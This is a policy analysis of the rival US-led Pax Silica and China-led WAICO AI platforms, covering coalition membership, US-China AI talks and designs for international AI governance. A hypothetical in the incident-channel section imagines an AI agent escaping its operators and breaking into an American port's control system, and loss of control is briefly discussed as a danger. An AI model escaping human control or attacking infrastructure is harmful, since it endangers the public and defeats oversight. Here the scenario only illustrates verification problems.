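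Washington and Beijing see Pax Silica's work on minerals very differently. China has near-monopolies on some critical minerals and has used them to retaliate in President Trump's tariff war (Taipei Times, 2026), so American officials have a defensive reason to find other suppliers. But a Reuters report republished by TechCentral said the purpose of making countries pick sides was to "starve China of resources" in the AI race. Chinese officials would be unlikely to see that aim as defensive.

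A state's intentions are harder to infer from its membership when membership decides who receives chips, models or training. Suppose that 100 states might join WAICO, of which 20 want to align with China against the United States and 80 want only training and cheap models. If states give up nothing by joining, all 20 of the first group and half of the second join, for a total of 60 members. An American official who knows only that a state is a member should put the chance that it is hostile at 20 in 60, or one in three.

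Suppose that Washington cuts off chips to anyone who joins, and only 8 of the 80 still think membership worthwhile. WAICO then has 28 members, of whom 20 are hostile, so the chance that a member is hostile rises to 71 percent. No government has changed its loyalties, but the threat has driven out most of the uncommitted members, and WAICO now looks like a hostile bloc because most of its remaining members are hostile. American officials might still count the smaller membership as a success. China could make the same calculation about Pax Silica.

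The numbers are invented, but they show why a demand to choose could be more dangerous than the existence of two groups.

### The American draft letter

All reports that Washington has made such a demand go back to an August 14, 2026 article by Michael Martina of Reuters, which described an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of June's AI Opportunity statement. According to the full text in TechCentral, officials wrote that a signature on the Pax Silica Declaration "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents", and Reuters could not establish when the letter would go out or whether the wording would change.

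The letter's key sentence would not bind all of its addressees, because it concerns the Pax Silica Declaration and some of them signed only the looser statement. unwire.hk's *美國擬逼 35 國選 AI 陣營 美國中國二揀一否則可能被杯葛* (2026) lists eleven of these countries, including Armenia, Bahrain, New Zealand, Poland and Türkiye. Joining WAICO would not break any promise they have made, but they would learn from the letter what moving closer to Washington would require.

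It is doubtful that the State Department ever sent the letter. A commentary in Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication, assumes that it reached Singapore in August, and says the Trump administration had assured Singapore in May that joining Pax Silica would not require it to choose. But *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, August 21, 2026) noted that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. When members of Singapore's parliament asked about both groups on September 9, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, did not mention a letter.

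The American tone was softer by October. Secretary of State Rubio met the foreign ministers of five Central Asian states in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, and told reporters that "Countries want to have as many relationships as possible", according to The Straits Times' *Rubio seeks to expand Central Asia ties with pomp-filled Uzbekistan visit*. Rubio was talking about diplomacy and trade in general, so he was not withdrawing the draft, but his remark fits poorly with an ultimatum a few weeks earlier, if there was one.

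Chinese officials also lobbied ASEAN governments heavily before WAICO's founding and offered them "exclusive privileges", according to an August report in the South China Morning Post cited in The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. An offer leaves a government freer to choose than a threat does. But Reuters reported that Beijing was weighing restrictions on foreign access to some of its leading models. If China adopted them and exempted WAICO's members, access to those models would also depend on membership in its bloc.

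### Kazakhstan and the governments in between

Kazakhstan is the only state known to belong to both groups. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, confirmed this on October 26, when Pax Silica had 25 signatories. Several other governments have dealings with both powers:

| Government | Pax Silica | WAICO |
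|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 | Signed July 2026 |
| Singapore | Founding signatory, December 2025 | Considering an invitation in September 2026 |
| European Union | Joined June 2026 | Invited October 2026 |
| India | Joined February 2026 | Outside |
| Uzbekistan | Outside | Signed July 2026; wants American technology |
| Türkiye | Signed only the AI Opportunity statement | Outside |

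Only one state has joined both platforms, fewer than chance would produce. Pax Silica's 25 signatories are the EU and 24 states, and at least 34 states had signed the WAICO agreement by early August. If governments had joined at random, about four would be in both (24 × 34 ÷ 193 ≈ 4.2). Most of this division arose before the letter leaked, so American pressure to choose cannot be the main reason for it. Wealth, location and older alliances probably explain more. Southeast Asia is similarly divided. Five ASEAN members (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar) were among WAICO's first 29 signatories, while Singapore and the Philippines take part in Pax Silica. Teo told parliament that ASEAN has no position on either platform, according to her ministry's transcript (MDDI, 2026).

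Kazakhstan has continued to work with China on AI despite US pressure. Four days after the Reuters report, its academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to build an AI platform for scientific research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). Kazakh and Chinese specialists are also working on models for managing water. In September The Times of Central Asia found that belonging to both groups had not stopped Kazakhstan from developing projects with either power.

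Kazakhstan has unusual bargaining power because it mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of what American reactor operators received, second only to Canada. If Washington expelled it from the coalition, American data centres would still need the electricity those reactors produce, and Kazakhstan would have less reason to favour the coalition. A small state with no minerals could not count on the same patience from Washington.

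Uzbekistan, which has joined only WAICO, has argued most plainly for refusing to choose. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to the president, said in August that American companies offer the most advanced chips and models while China offers far cheaper open ones, and that "we would like to have access to both." Rui Ma, an analyst of China quoted in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, argued that the letter could do Washington more harm than good, because onlookers would see one side restricting access and the other offering it.

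### How far the two groups resemble Cold War blocs

Akıllı compares Pax Silica and WAICO to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), founded in 1949, and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, founded in 1955. Akıllı argues that rival powers eventually use their strength to build institutions, which lock in their advantage and make followers easier to keep in line. Akıllı accepts that the comparison has limits. Soviet tanks held the Warsaw Pact together, while members today are bound by dependence on one power's technology. Kazakhstan's membership in both groups would also have been unthinkable during the Cold War. A state's location is fixed, but it can host American and Chinese systems in the same city.

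NATO's members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, but neither Pax Silica nor WAICO asks its members to defend one another. At least on paper, a quarrel over a data centre in Kazakhstan would therefore oblige nobody to fight. This difference from Cold War alliances, which could drag distant countries into a local war, matters a great deal for the risk of war and weakens the comparison.

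Akıllı expects the deepest division to be in people's beliefs. A society that relies on foreign models also takes on their developers' choices about which sources to trust and which questions to avoid. Two populations could then form incompatible beliefs about the same border dispute, which might make compromise harder. The idea is plausible, but Akıllı describes the effect as largely invisible and does not measure it.

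The Caixin Global commentary predicts that AI hardware will split into an American and a Chinese system more completely than AI models will. Governments can count advanced chips and stop them at a border, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and developers can train cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones without leaving much trace. The split would be expensive for everyone and would make neither side secure, because capabilities would still leak.

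This fits recent events better than the Cold War comparison does. In August American officials were examining how Chinese companies rent access to chips they cannot buy, The Next Web reported. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Meanwhile, American companies continue to adopt Chinese models. The commentary's claim that Singapore cannot choose, because a ban on Chinese models would hollow out its economy, is less convincing. The draft letter, as quoted, was about membership of rival initiatives, so Singapore could decline WAICO's invitation and keep using the models.

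Separate chip supply chains could raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Beijing claims the island as its territory, and Taiwan has endorsed Pax Silica's principles. The United States and China would both suffer serious economic damage if fighting stopped Taiwan's factories. If each built a complete supply chain at home, that damage would shrink, which would weaken one reason for caution. The size of this effect is uncertain, because leaders who care enough about Taiwan might accept the damage. China's efforts to make its own chips also began well before Pax Silica, so the coalition can have added only a little to them.

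Yurieva sets out three possible futures rather than a two-sided picture. In the first, the EU stays in Pax Silica while regulating AI in its own way and building its own industry. The second is two competing camps, and the third is a break-up in which some countries set up regional alternatives. She thinks the first is most likely, but does not know how long the EU's partners will tolerate its double position. European governments have mobilised €200 billion for AI, yet foreign companies own much of the new infrastructure, so the EU has less independence than its plans suggest.

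For now, her first future most closely matches how governments behave. States have sorted into two groups, but neither group has expelled a member or required exclusive membership, and no state is known to have changed its military plans because a neighbour signed either declaration. That could change quickly. A published American rule against dual membership, or the expulsion of Kazakhstan, would be better evidence that the division is hardening than another round of signatures.

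### Where governments discuss military AI

A security dilemma does the most damage when it involves armies, and the new platforms leave out military AI. The General Assembly limited the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue to non-military AI, and neither WAICO's published aims nor Pax Silica's declarations restrict weapons. The line between military and non-military AI is hard to draw in practice. For example, the Panel can report on cyberattacks by criminals, but it would have to leave out how an army might use the same model.

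Governments have discussed weapons in two other places. One is a group of government experts in Geneva that works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty later extended to ban blinding lasers. The group discusses autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In 2023 the treaty's members asked it to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for their 2026 review conference, and Guterres wanted a binding treaty by then. The group's mandate has now ended, and no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force.

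Even complete success would have given governments only a text on which to base negotiations. The group also works by consensus, so any of the states with the most to give up, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel, can block a result. The General Assembly does not need consensus. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against and 15 states abstaining. Such a vote shows what most states want but does not stop anyone from building the weapons.

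The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI. At The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. About as many endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not.

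Rival platforms cannot have caused most of this decline, because China held back in Seoul more than a year before Pax Silica existed. A likelier reason is that the summits moved from general statements to specific commitments while both armies were finding more uses for AI. The gap does leave the smaller members of every platform without a regular place to raise the subject. Iran, for example, took its complaint about American and Israeli targeting to WAICO.

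### The dialogue, the incident channel and Shenzhen

The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly, holding their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that the two sides had different aims. The American side, led by the White House's national security staff and the State Department, treated the meeting as a way to manage dangers. China seemed to value it mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

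Trump and Xi revived the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. They did not begin in that time. In late July, according to Quartz (2026), the two governments had yet to settle who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and China wanted technical talks instead of political ones.

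The next announcement came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would hold its next exchange by November. They had also agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called the subject artificial intelligence throughout its announcement of the same agreement.

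Trump and Xi disagreed about more than the name. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke at the White House about the two countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control. An Agence France-Presse report published by CNA, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, called the summit "short on breakthroughs".

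The incident channel is the more useful half of the agreement, but the White House gave no starting date. InfoCom noted that the two governments had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what each would tell the other. The lack of agreement on what to tell each other matters most. If an AI agent on Chinese servers broke into the control system of an American port, China could use the channel to explain that the agent had escaped its operators. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the message alone should persuade few officials in Washington. Logs of the agent's instructions would be more persuasive, as would an offer to shut down the servers while Americans watched, because a real attacker would be reluctant to provide either.

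A communication channel also works only if both sides answer, and the American and Chinese governments are most likely to stop talking in the kind of crisis for which they need it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement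 in any written statement released after the talks.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the promise is much broader than the one in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would also be the most important agreement yet on military AI. But nobody has written it down, and "involved" could mean as little as an officer approving a hundred targets an hour from a list drawn up by a machine.

### Whether two powers are enough

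There is a strong case for leaving the matter to Washington and Beijing. The United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, and only they can quickly stop what their own laboratories and armies are doing. They can also share secrets with each other that neither would share with 193 governments. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, is a good precedent because it made every other country safer without giving them a seat in the talks. Recent events also suggest that direct diplomacy can improve while the platforms compete. The September agreement came six weeks after the draft letter leaked, and the Shenzhen talks came in the same month that ten Pax Silica members signed a new security declaration.

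Some weaknesses of two-party deals come from the particular parties involved. Each agreement so far depends on the personal dealings of two leaders, one of whom leaves office in January 2029. The AI channel is recorded in one line of a fact sheet, whereas the 1963 hotline had a signed memorandum that specified its cable route and equipment.

Other countries have to rely on the United States and China to pass on what they learn. Neither government promised in its September announcement to warn a third country about an incident, even one involving a model that country's hospitals or banks depend on. Japan and South Korea, which would be close to any fighting over Taiwan, might hear through their alliances with the United States. Members of WAICO might hear from China, but WAICO's published aims do not oblige China to tell them.

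The two powers could also make an agreement that benefits them both and harms others. Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors is sensible in the case of terrorists. But the simplest way to achieve it would be to stop releasing strong open-weight models, which Uzbekistan's government hopes to get from China. Neither Uzbekistan's government nor any other would have a say in that decision.

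## Designs that could bring the rival efforts together

Five designs could connect the rival efforts: a deal between the United States and China that other countries could later join and amend, a division of labour under the UN, a common system for incidents and tests, certification of whole countries, and a single new agency. The first would give other countries some say in the deal. The United States and China can each act through their own platforms, so they will adopt a design only if it offers them more than carrying on as they are.

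### Dividing the work among existing bodies

Governments could keep every existing body, give each one a task, and have the UN track who does what. Camelli and de Mooij put the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220 in November 2025, so a small ministry would benefit just from knowing which ones matter to it.

The best-known method for linking their rules is "anchors and hooks". It comes from *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft that the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, and the Brookings-CEPS forum discussed it in April 2026. An anchor is a text that others build on, such as a shared definition of AI. A hook extends an anchor to another subject or adds technical detail. The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, for example, can be an anchor for rules on identifying risks. It becomes a hook when regulators connect it to the transparency duties in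 the EU's AI Act. A company might then give a European regulator answers it had already written for the OECD. Microsoft sells in most countries and would save money if their rules fitted together, but so would smaller firms.

The method links texts and leaves open which organisation should do what. Camelli and de Mooij's proposals for the UN could fill that gap in four steps:

1. The Secretary-General maps the existing bodies and the gaps between them.
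2. Governments identify which body is best placed to lead on each subject.
3. The UN sets a minimum standard for documents on risk and disclosure, and offers templates for governments that want to recognise one another's rules.
4. A council, a committee of UN agencies or an observatory keeps the arrangement up to date.

The roadmap was planned to take 24 months, with six for scoping, twelve for studying the issues and six for turning the results into a negotiated text.

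Under one possible design, the UN would organise a division of work in which the OECD handled incident categories, the safety institutes handled testing methods, WAICO handled training and Pax Silica handled supply chains. The United States would keep its clubs, and many of the shared reference texts would be ones it had helped to write, but it would have to accept the UN as organiser, which it has refused to do. China would gain recognition for WAICO but would have to build on Western texts. This may be a smaller concession than it seems, because China endorsed the G20's 2019 principles, which draw on the OECD's. Other countries would have fewer contradictory requirements to reconcile, but they would still have no vote in the clubs that wrote most of the rules.

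The design is weakest where the platforms compete. Both powers want to influence national AI laws, so neither is likely to confine its platform to training or supply chains. Camelli and de Mooij expected some resistance from the G7 process and the summits' backers, and pointed to similar tension over tax, where UN talks run alongside an OECD framework. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports other worries among the forum's participants. Officials might call so many texts foundational that the label stops being useful ("anchor inflation"), and harmonised rules might weaken until everyone will accept them.

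The mapping could begin at once, without Washington's permission. Participants suggested combining three existing OECD resources, which cover policies in more than 80 countries, technical standards and tools, and company reports. That would make it an OECD project, however, and China is not a member.

### A common incident format and shared tests

Governments could also leave the platforms as they are and agree only on how to exchange safety information. Faveri and colleagues call the broader aim regulatory interoperability, meaning deliberate overlap between countries' rules, intended partly to stop companies from seeking out the most lenient regulator. Participants in the forum's April session wanted shared definitions, benchmarks and testing procedures as the basis for mutual recognition, in which one body accepts another's tests as equal to its own.

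A practical version could work as follows:

1. Officials agree on what counts as an incident and separate near misses from events that caused harm.
2. Each country adds a short common form to its own reporting system. The form names the model and version, what happened, how serious it was and whether anyone has fixed it.
3. A contact office in each country exchanges the forms.
4. Testers in several countries run the same tests on one open-weight model and compare their results until they understand the differences.
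5. Each country starts to use the others' raw results but draws its own conclusions from them.

The fifth step stops short of accepting a foreign certificate, and nuclear inspection offers a good precedent for it. Two organisations check that civil nuclear plants in Europe do not divert material to weapons. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has had its own inspectors since around 1960. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works worldwide, negotiated an agreement with Euratom in the early 1970s, after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force. The agreement required them to cooperate and avoid unnecessary duplication.

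The IAEA and Euratom duplicated a great deal of work. At some plants IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work, and at others the two sent joint teams. Thorstensen and Chitumbo estimated in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the two organisations took more than 600 samples for analysis in 1990, when about half as many would have been enough. The organisations were also developing separate video surveillance systems. According to *How Euratom evaluates five years New Partnership Approach IAEA*, a joint review in 1991 found that the IAEA was using far more inspectors in Europe than it needed elsewhere.

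On April 28, 1992, IAEA head Hans Blix and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person". An inspector from either side could do a task, and quality checks let the other side rely on the result. The two sides shared laboratories and equipment and used sealed cameras in place of some visits. Euratom's staff could install and remove the cameras, whose seals would show any tampering, and the two sides jointly reviewed the recordings in Luxembourg.

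Blix's one firm limit was that the IAEA would not delegate its responsibilities. It had to see all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, reported that its inspections in the countries concerned fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200. The closure of two large plants accounts for part of that drop, but inspections at one German fuel factory also fell, from 450 person-days to 65.

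AI testers could adopt the same limit. A British institute might accept the transcripts and scores from a Chinese test, check a sample of them, and decide for itself whether the model was safe. Dividing the work would also let scarce testers cover more models. Suppose again that each bloc has a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw, and that there are twenty models with one flaw each. If each bloc can test ten models, they would find 8.4 flaws on average by testing the same ten and 12 by dividing the twenty. But dividing the work means only one bloc tests each model, so both should still test the most dangerous ones.

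The United States would learn more about Chinese models that its own companies use, and China's tests would gain acceptance abroad. Countries without their own testers would receive test results. In return, both powers would have to share bad news about their own companies, and an incident report can reveal what a model can do.

The nuclear inspectors had advantages that AI testers lack. Euratom had more than thirty years of experience, its members and the IAEA wanted the same outcome, and both organisations had a legal right to enter the plants. Inspectors could also weigh uranium and count fuel rods, whereas an AI developer can change a model overnight. Even so, the two organisations needed about twenty years to stop duplicating each other's work.

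Once testers trust one another, they can adopt stricter rules for accepting one another's results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes schemes run by the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, in which members review one another's certifiers and may not repeat a test that another member has done. AI testing is nowhere near that stage. Kenya might be the best place to begin, because it belongs to the safety institutes' network and has signed the WAICO agreement. Its testers could run a Chinese benchmark and a British one on the same downloaded model without China or Britain opening a laboratory to the other.

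### A narrow agreement between the two powers

The United States and China could start with an agreement covering only two or three dangers that both want to avoid. They already have a bilateral dialogue and a promised incident channel, so they would not need a new forum. The agreement would define each danger and what each side must do when it occurs, such as send a warning within a day, preserve the computer logs and answer questions. After a trial period, they would open the agreement to other states.

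This sequence has worked before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in less than two weeks, then opened it to all states. More than 100 joined, although China and France did not. Washington and Moscow also wrote the first drafts of the NPT and presented identical texts in August 1967. States without nuclear weapons obtained promises of help with civil nuclear energy and of disarmament negotiations before the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

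*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean. An agreement on a few dangers requires less common ground, but both governments must still feel threatened by the same thing.

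Tech Policy Press' *A proposed scheme for international diplomacy on AI governance* recommends that governments begin by cooperating against the danger of an AI system escaping human control. They would set aside their feuds to face it, as they might in an alien invasion. The agreement would cover only technical cooperation, leaving out human rights and other values that some states do not share. Governments already cooperate on aviation safety without agreeing about rights. But loss of control is probably the wrong danger to start with, because the Trump administration dismisses such fears. Preventing misuse by criminals and terrorists is a more promising start, since Bessent has already named it as an aim of the talks.

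According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the Brookings-CEPS forum also suggested that the powers cooperate on responding to incidents involving open-weight models and on reporting risks to the financial system. Finance is a sensible choice because Chinese and American banks are connected and their regulators are used to exchanging information.

Under the agreement, each power would lose some secrecy and some freedom to act. In return, the United States would receive warnings about Chinese systems, and China would be treated as an equal. Neither would have to give up Pax Silica or WAICO. Other states would benefit from fewer accidents, but they would have no say until the agreement opened to them. They might refuse to join if the text was already fixed, or if it limited the open models they rely on. Washington and Beijing could reduce this problem by including a right to warnings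 for every member and a date for renegotiation.

A lack of trust would limit what the two sides could share. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that more complex technology required closer technical cooperation and much more trust, because explaining it could expose secrets. By that reasoning, the two governments should start with simple exchanges such as incident warnings and leave methods for controlling advanced models until later.

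Safety cooperation might also speed up the race. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase risk, because developers respond by releasing less mature systems sooner. The result is theoretical, but it is a reason to prefer duties to warn and pause over a general exchange of safety techniques.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether countries regulate AI properly, so it would not need to inspect each company. Several industries already work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how countries supervise their airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's oversight falls below ICAO's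 standards. China and the EU have related rules, so a country whose airlines want to fly to the largest markets must meet at least some of the standards.

For AI, the scheme would have five steps:

1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up their own regulators and licensing systems.
2. They agree on minimum standards through the new organisation.
3. The organisation audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies those that pass.
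4. Certified countries stop importing products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling them advanced chips.
5. A country that fails to apply these trade rules loses its own certificate.

The fifth step makes punishment automatic. When a state breaks an ordinary treaty, each of the others must find the political will to punish it, and each would prefer that someone else bore the burden. Under this scheme, Brazil would risk its own access to the other certified markets if it kept buying from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues cited a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims.

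As an example of the standards, Trager and colleagues suggested requiring licences for companies, for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and for models whose training used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Many models exceed that last figure in 2026, and they expected regulators to adjust it. The organisation would inspect companies directly only when a government asked it to, which would help countries that could not afford a regulator. The United States and China could keep foreign inspectors out of their laboratories, because their own officials would deal with the companies.

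Whether a country joins depends on which countries have already joined. Suppose its companies sell $100 billion of AI products abroad each year, and the standards would cost them $15 billion. If certified countries buy $10 billion of those products, the country loses less by giving up those sales than by joining, but if they buy $40 billion, it loses less by joining. The first members therefore need to include several large markets. Trager and colleagues thought a small group might have to start, and that its existence could push other states towards a broader agreement.

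Each power would gain some assurance that the other regulated its industry, and both would keep their trade secrets. They would lose the freedom to relax their own rules, which is a serious objection for an administration that wants lighter regulation everywhere. Poorer countries would gain monitoring they could not pay for themselves, but they could lose access to chips if they failed an audit. Trager and colleagues wanted a board that protected both groups, with places for countries at the frontier of AI, countries behind it and independent experts.

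The certification scheme could make the rivalry worse if governments adopted it only partially. If the United States certified its partners in Pax Silica and China certified WAICO's members, governments such as Kazakhstan's would have to choose the market they needed more. A loose division between the platforms would become a trade barrier. Trager and colleagues warned that the scheme might unravel if a major market left.

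Border controls are also harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A customs officer can see a plane but cannot easily tell that an American delivery company uses a Chinese model its engineers downloaded. Trager and colleagues acknowledged that export controls would need to change to work for software. The scheme is more practical for chips and openly sold AI services than for open-weight models. It also covers only civilian AI.

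### One new agency and its voting problem

Governments could instead create one agency to write rules, inspect laboratories and report violations. Hatz notes that in 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested a body like the IAEA. States would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, appoint staff and give inspectors access to the most advanced developers. A single agency would end the confusion over which body decides, but it would need a voting rule that the leading AI powers and most other states would accept.

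The uneven distribution of computing power makes it hard to bring the rival efforts together. The UN Panel estimates that the United States has about 75 percent, China 15 percent, and all other countries 10 percent. If votes were allocated by computing power and decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the United States could pass any measure alone and block any measure it opposed.

If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, a two-thirds majority would require 129 votes. The main developing-country bloc lists 134 members, and it would have enough votes even without Palestine, which is not a UN member, and China, which calls itself a partner of the group. Its members could together adopt rules for laboratories in California even if every country with a leading AI industry objected. In practice they often disagree, but an American senator deciding whether to ratify the treaty would consider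 what the voting rule allowed.

Negotiators could require both majorities, so that a decision needed two thirds of states and two thirds of computing power.

| Rule | Who could pass a decision alone | Who could block one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of computing power | United States | United States |
| More than 85 percent of computing power | Nobody | United States; China |
| Two thirds of states | The developing-country bloc | The developing-country bloc |
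| Two thirds of states and of computing power | Nobody | United States; the developing-country bloc |

The last rule would make the agency both representative and acceptable to the strongest power, but each side would have a veto. China would have no veto of its own, because its 15 percent share of computing power is too small to block that vote and it would need 64 other states to block the vote of states. Raising the computing threshold above 85 percent would give China a veto too, making it more willing to join but the agency less able to act.

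A softer weighting would not remove the problem. If votes followed the square root of computing power, and ten other countries each held 1 percent of that power, the United States would have about 38 percent of the votes, China 17 percent and the ten others 44 percent. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could no longer decide alone, but it could still block any decision, and countries without supercomputers would have no votes. Any formula based on computing power would also give countries more votes for building more data centres, which the agency is supposed to supervise.

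Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note, lists several other organisations that combine different kinds of majority. Most decisions of the EU's Council need 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the population. The International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, divides its council into groups of states with different interests, and important decisions need a majority in each group. The US Senate has still not approved the treaty that created the authority, even though negotiators changed the rules in 1994 to meet American objections. The lack of weighted voting, which Forethought gives as the reason for the American absence, is therefore at most part of the reason.

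Intelsat, the satellite organisation of the 1960s, is a more encouraging case. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone but wanted the goodwill that came with an international one. Early on, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days. Members later adopted a two-thirds rule. A country that leads in a technology may therefore share control if it keeps most of it at first and values other countries' opinions. The Trump administration has shown little interest in winning such goodwill on AI.

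In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which a UN authority would have controlled uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could raise the same objection to an AI agency that froze the present distribution of computing power.

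The two powers would gain inspections of each other, and smaller states would gain a formal voice, but both powers would have to admit foreign inspectors to their most secret laboratories. Trager and colleagues noted that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. A narrow agency would be easier to accept. For example, the registry of serious security incidents that some 400 scientists requested in October 2026 could operate without inspectors or binding votes.

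### How the rival cyber talks became one

Rival processes have merged at the UN before. In 2018 the General Assembly created two sets of talks on how states should behave in cyberspace. It approved a Russian-sponsored working group, open to every member, by 119 votes to 46 on December 5, and a US-sponsored small group of government experts by 138 votes to 12 on December 22. The votes in favour total 257, so at least 64 of the UN's 193 members supported both.

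Both groups produced agreed reports in 2021. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how having two groups strained smaller states, which had to find experts for both sets of meetings. A second open working group began in 2021 with a mandate to establish regular dialogue on the subject at the UN. Its members had not agreed whether that dialogue should have a permanent forum, and in 2022 the talks nearly split again. France and its partners won a vote for a separate conference in 2026 to create a standing programme, while Russia won a vote to keep all proposals inside the working group.

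The prospect of two tracks led many governments to insist on one. The working group's chair, Singapore's ambassador, started with general principles and left the hardest questions until later. In 2023 members agreed on a single permanent mechanism, and in 2024 they settled most of its structure. They took features from each rival proposal but avoided the proposals' names. Members adopted the final report by consensus in July 2025, while Russia was still at war with Ukraine, and the Assembly formally created the Global Mechanism that December.

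The UN Global Mechanism on ICT security held its first full session in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. Members will hold a plenary every year and a review conference in 2030, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the first meetings of the two thematic groups for December 7 to 11. The merger did not settle the Mechanism's purpose. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that an organisational session in March ended without agreement on an agenda. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia was still pressing for legally binding rules in July. Proposals to review what states do in practice, or to set up a dedicated group to negotiate new rules, did not win consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society group, questioned what had been given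 up to reach consensus.

AI governance shares some of the conditions that made this possible. Small governments again face too many meetings, and they can use the 2027–28 review of the Global Digital Compact as a deadline when pressing for fewer. The General Assembly has also adopted AI resolutions by consensus, though these offer less to build on than the agreed norms that cyber negotiators had.

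The AI platforms lack other conditions that helped the cyber tracks merge. The General Assembly created both cyber tracks, so it could replace them with one, but it has no authority over Pax Silica or over WAICO, which rests on its own treaty. The United States and Russia took part in the same open working group throughout, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the other's AI platform. Dozens of states backed both cyber tracks, while only Kazakhstan is known to have joined both AI platforms. The cyber tracks offered governments only meetings, while the AI platforms offer chips, training and investment, so a government that left one would lose more.

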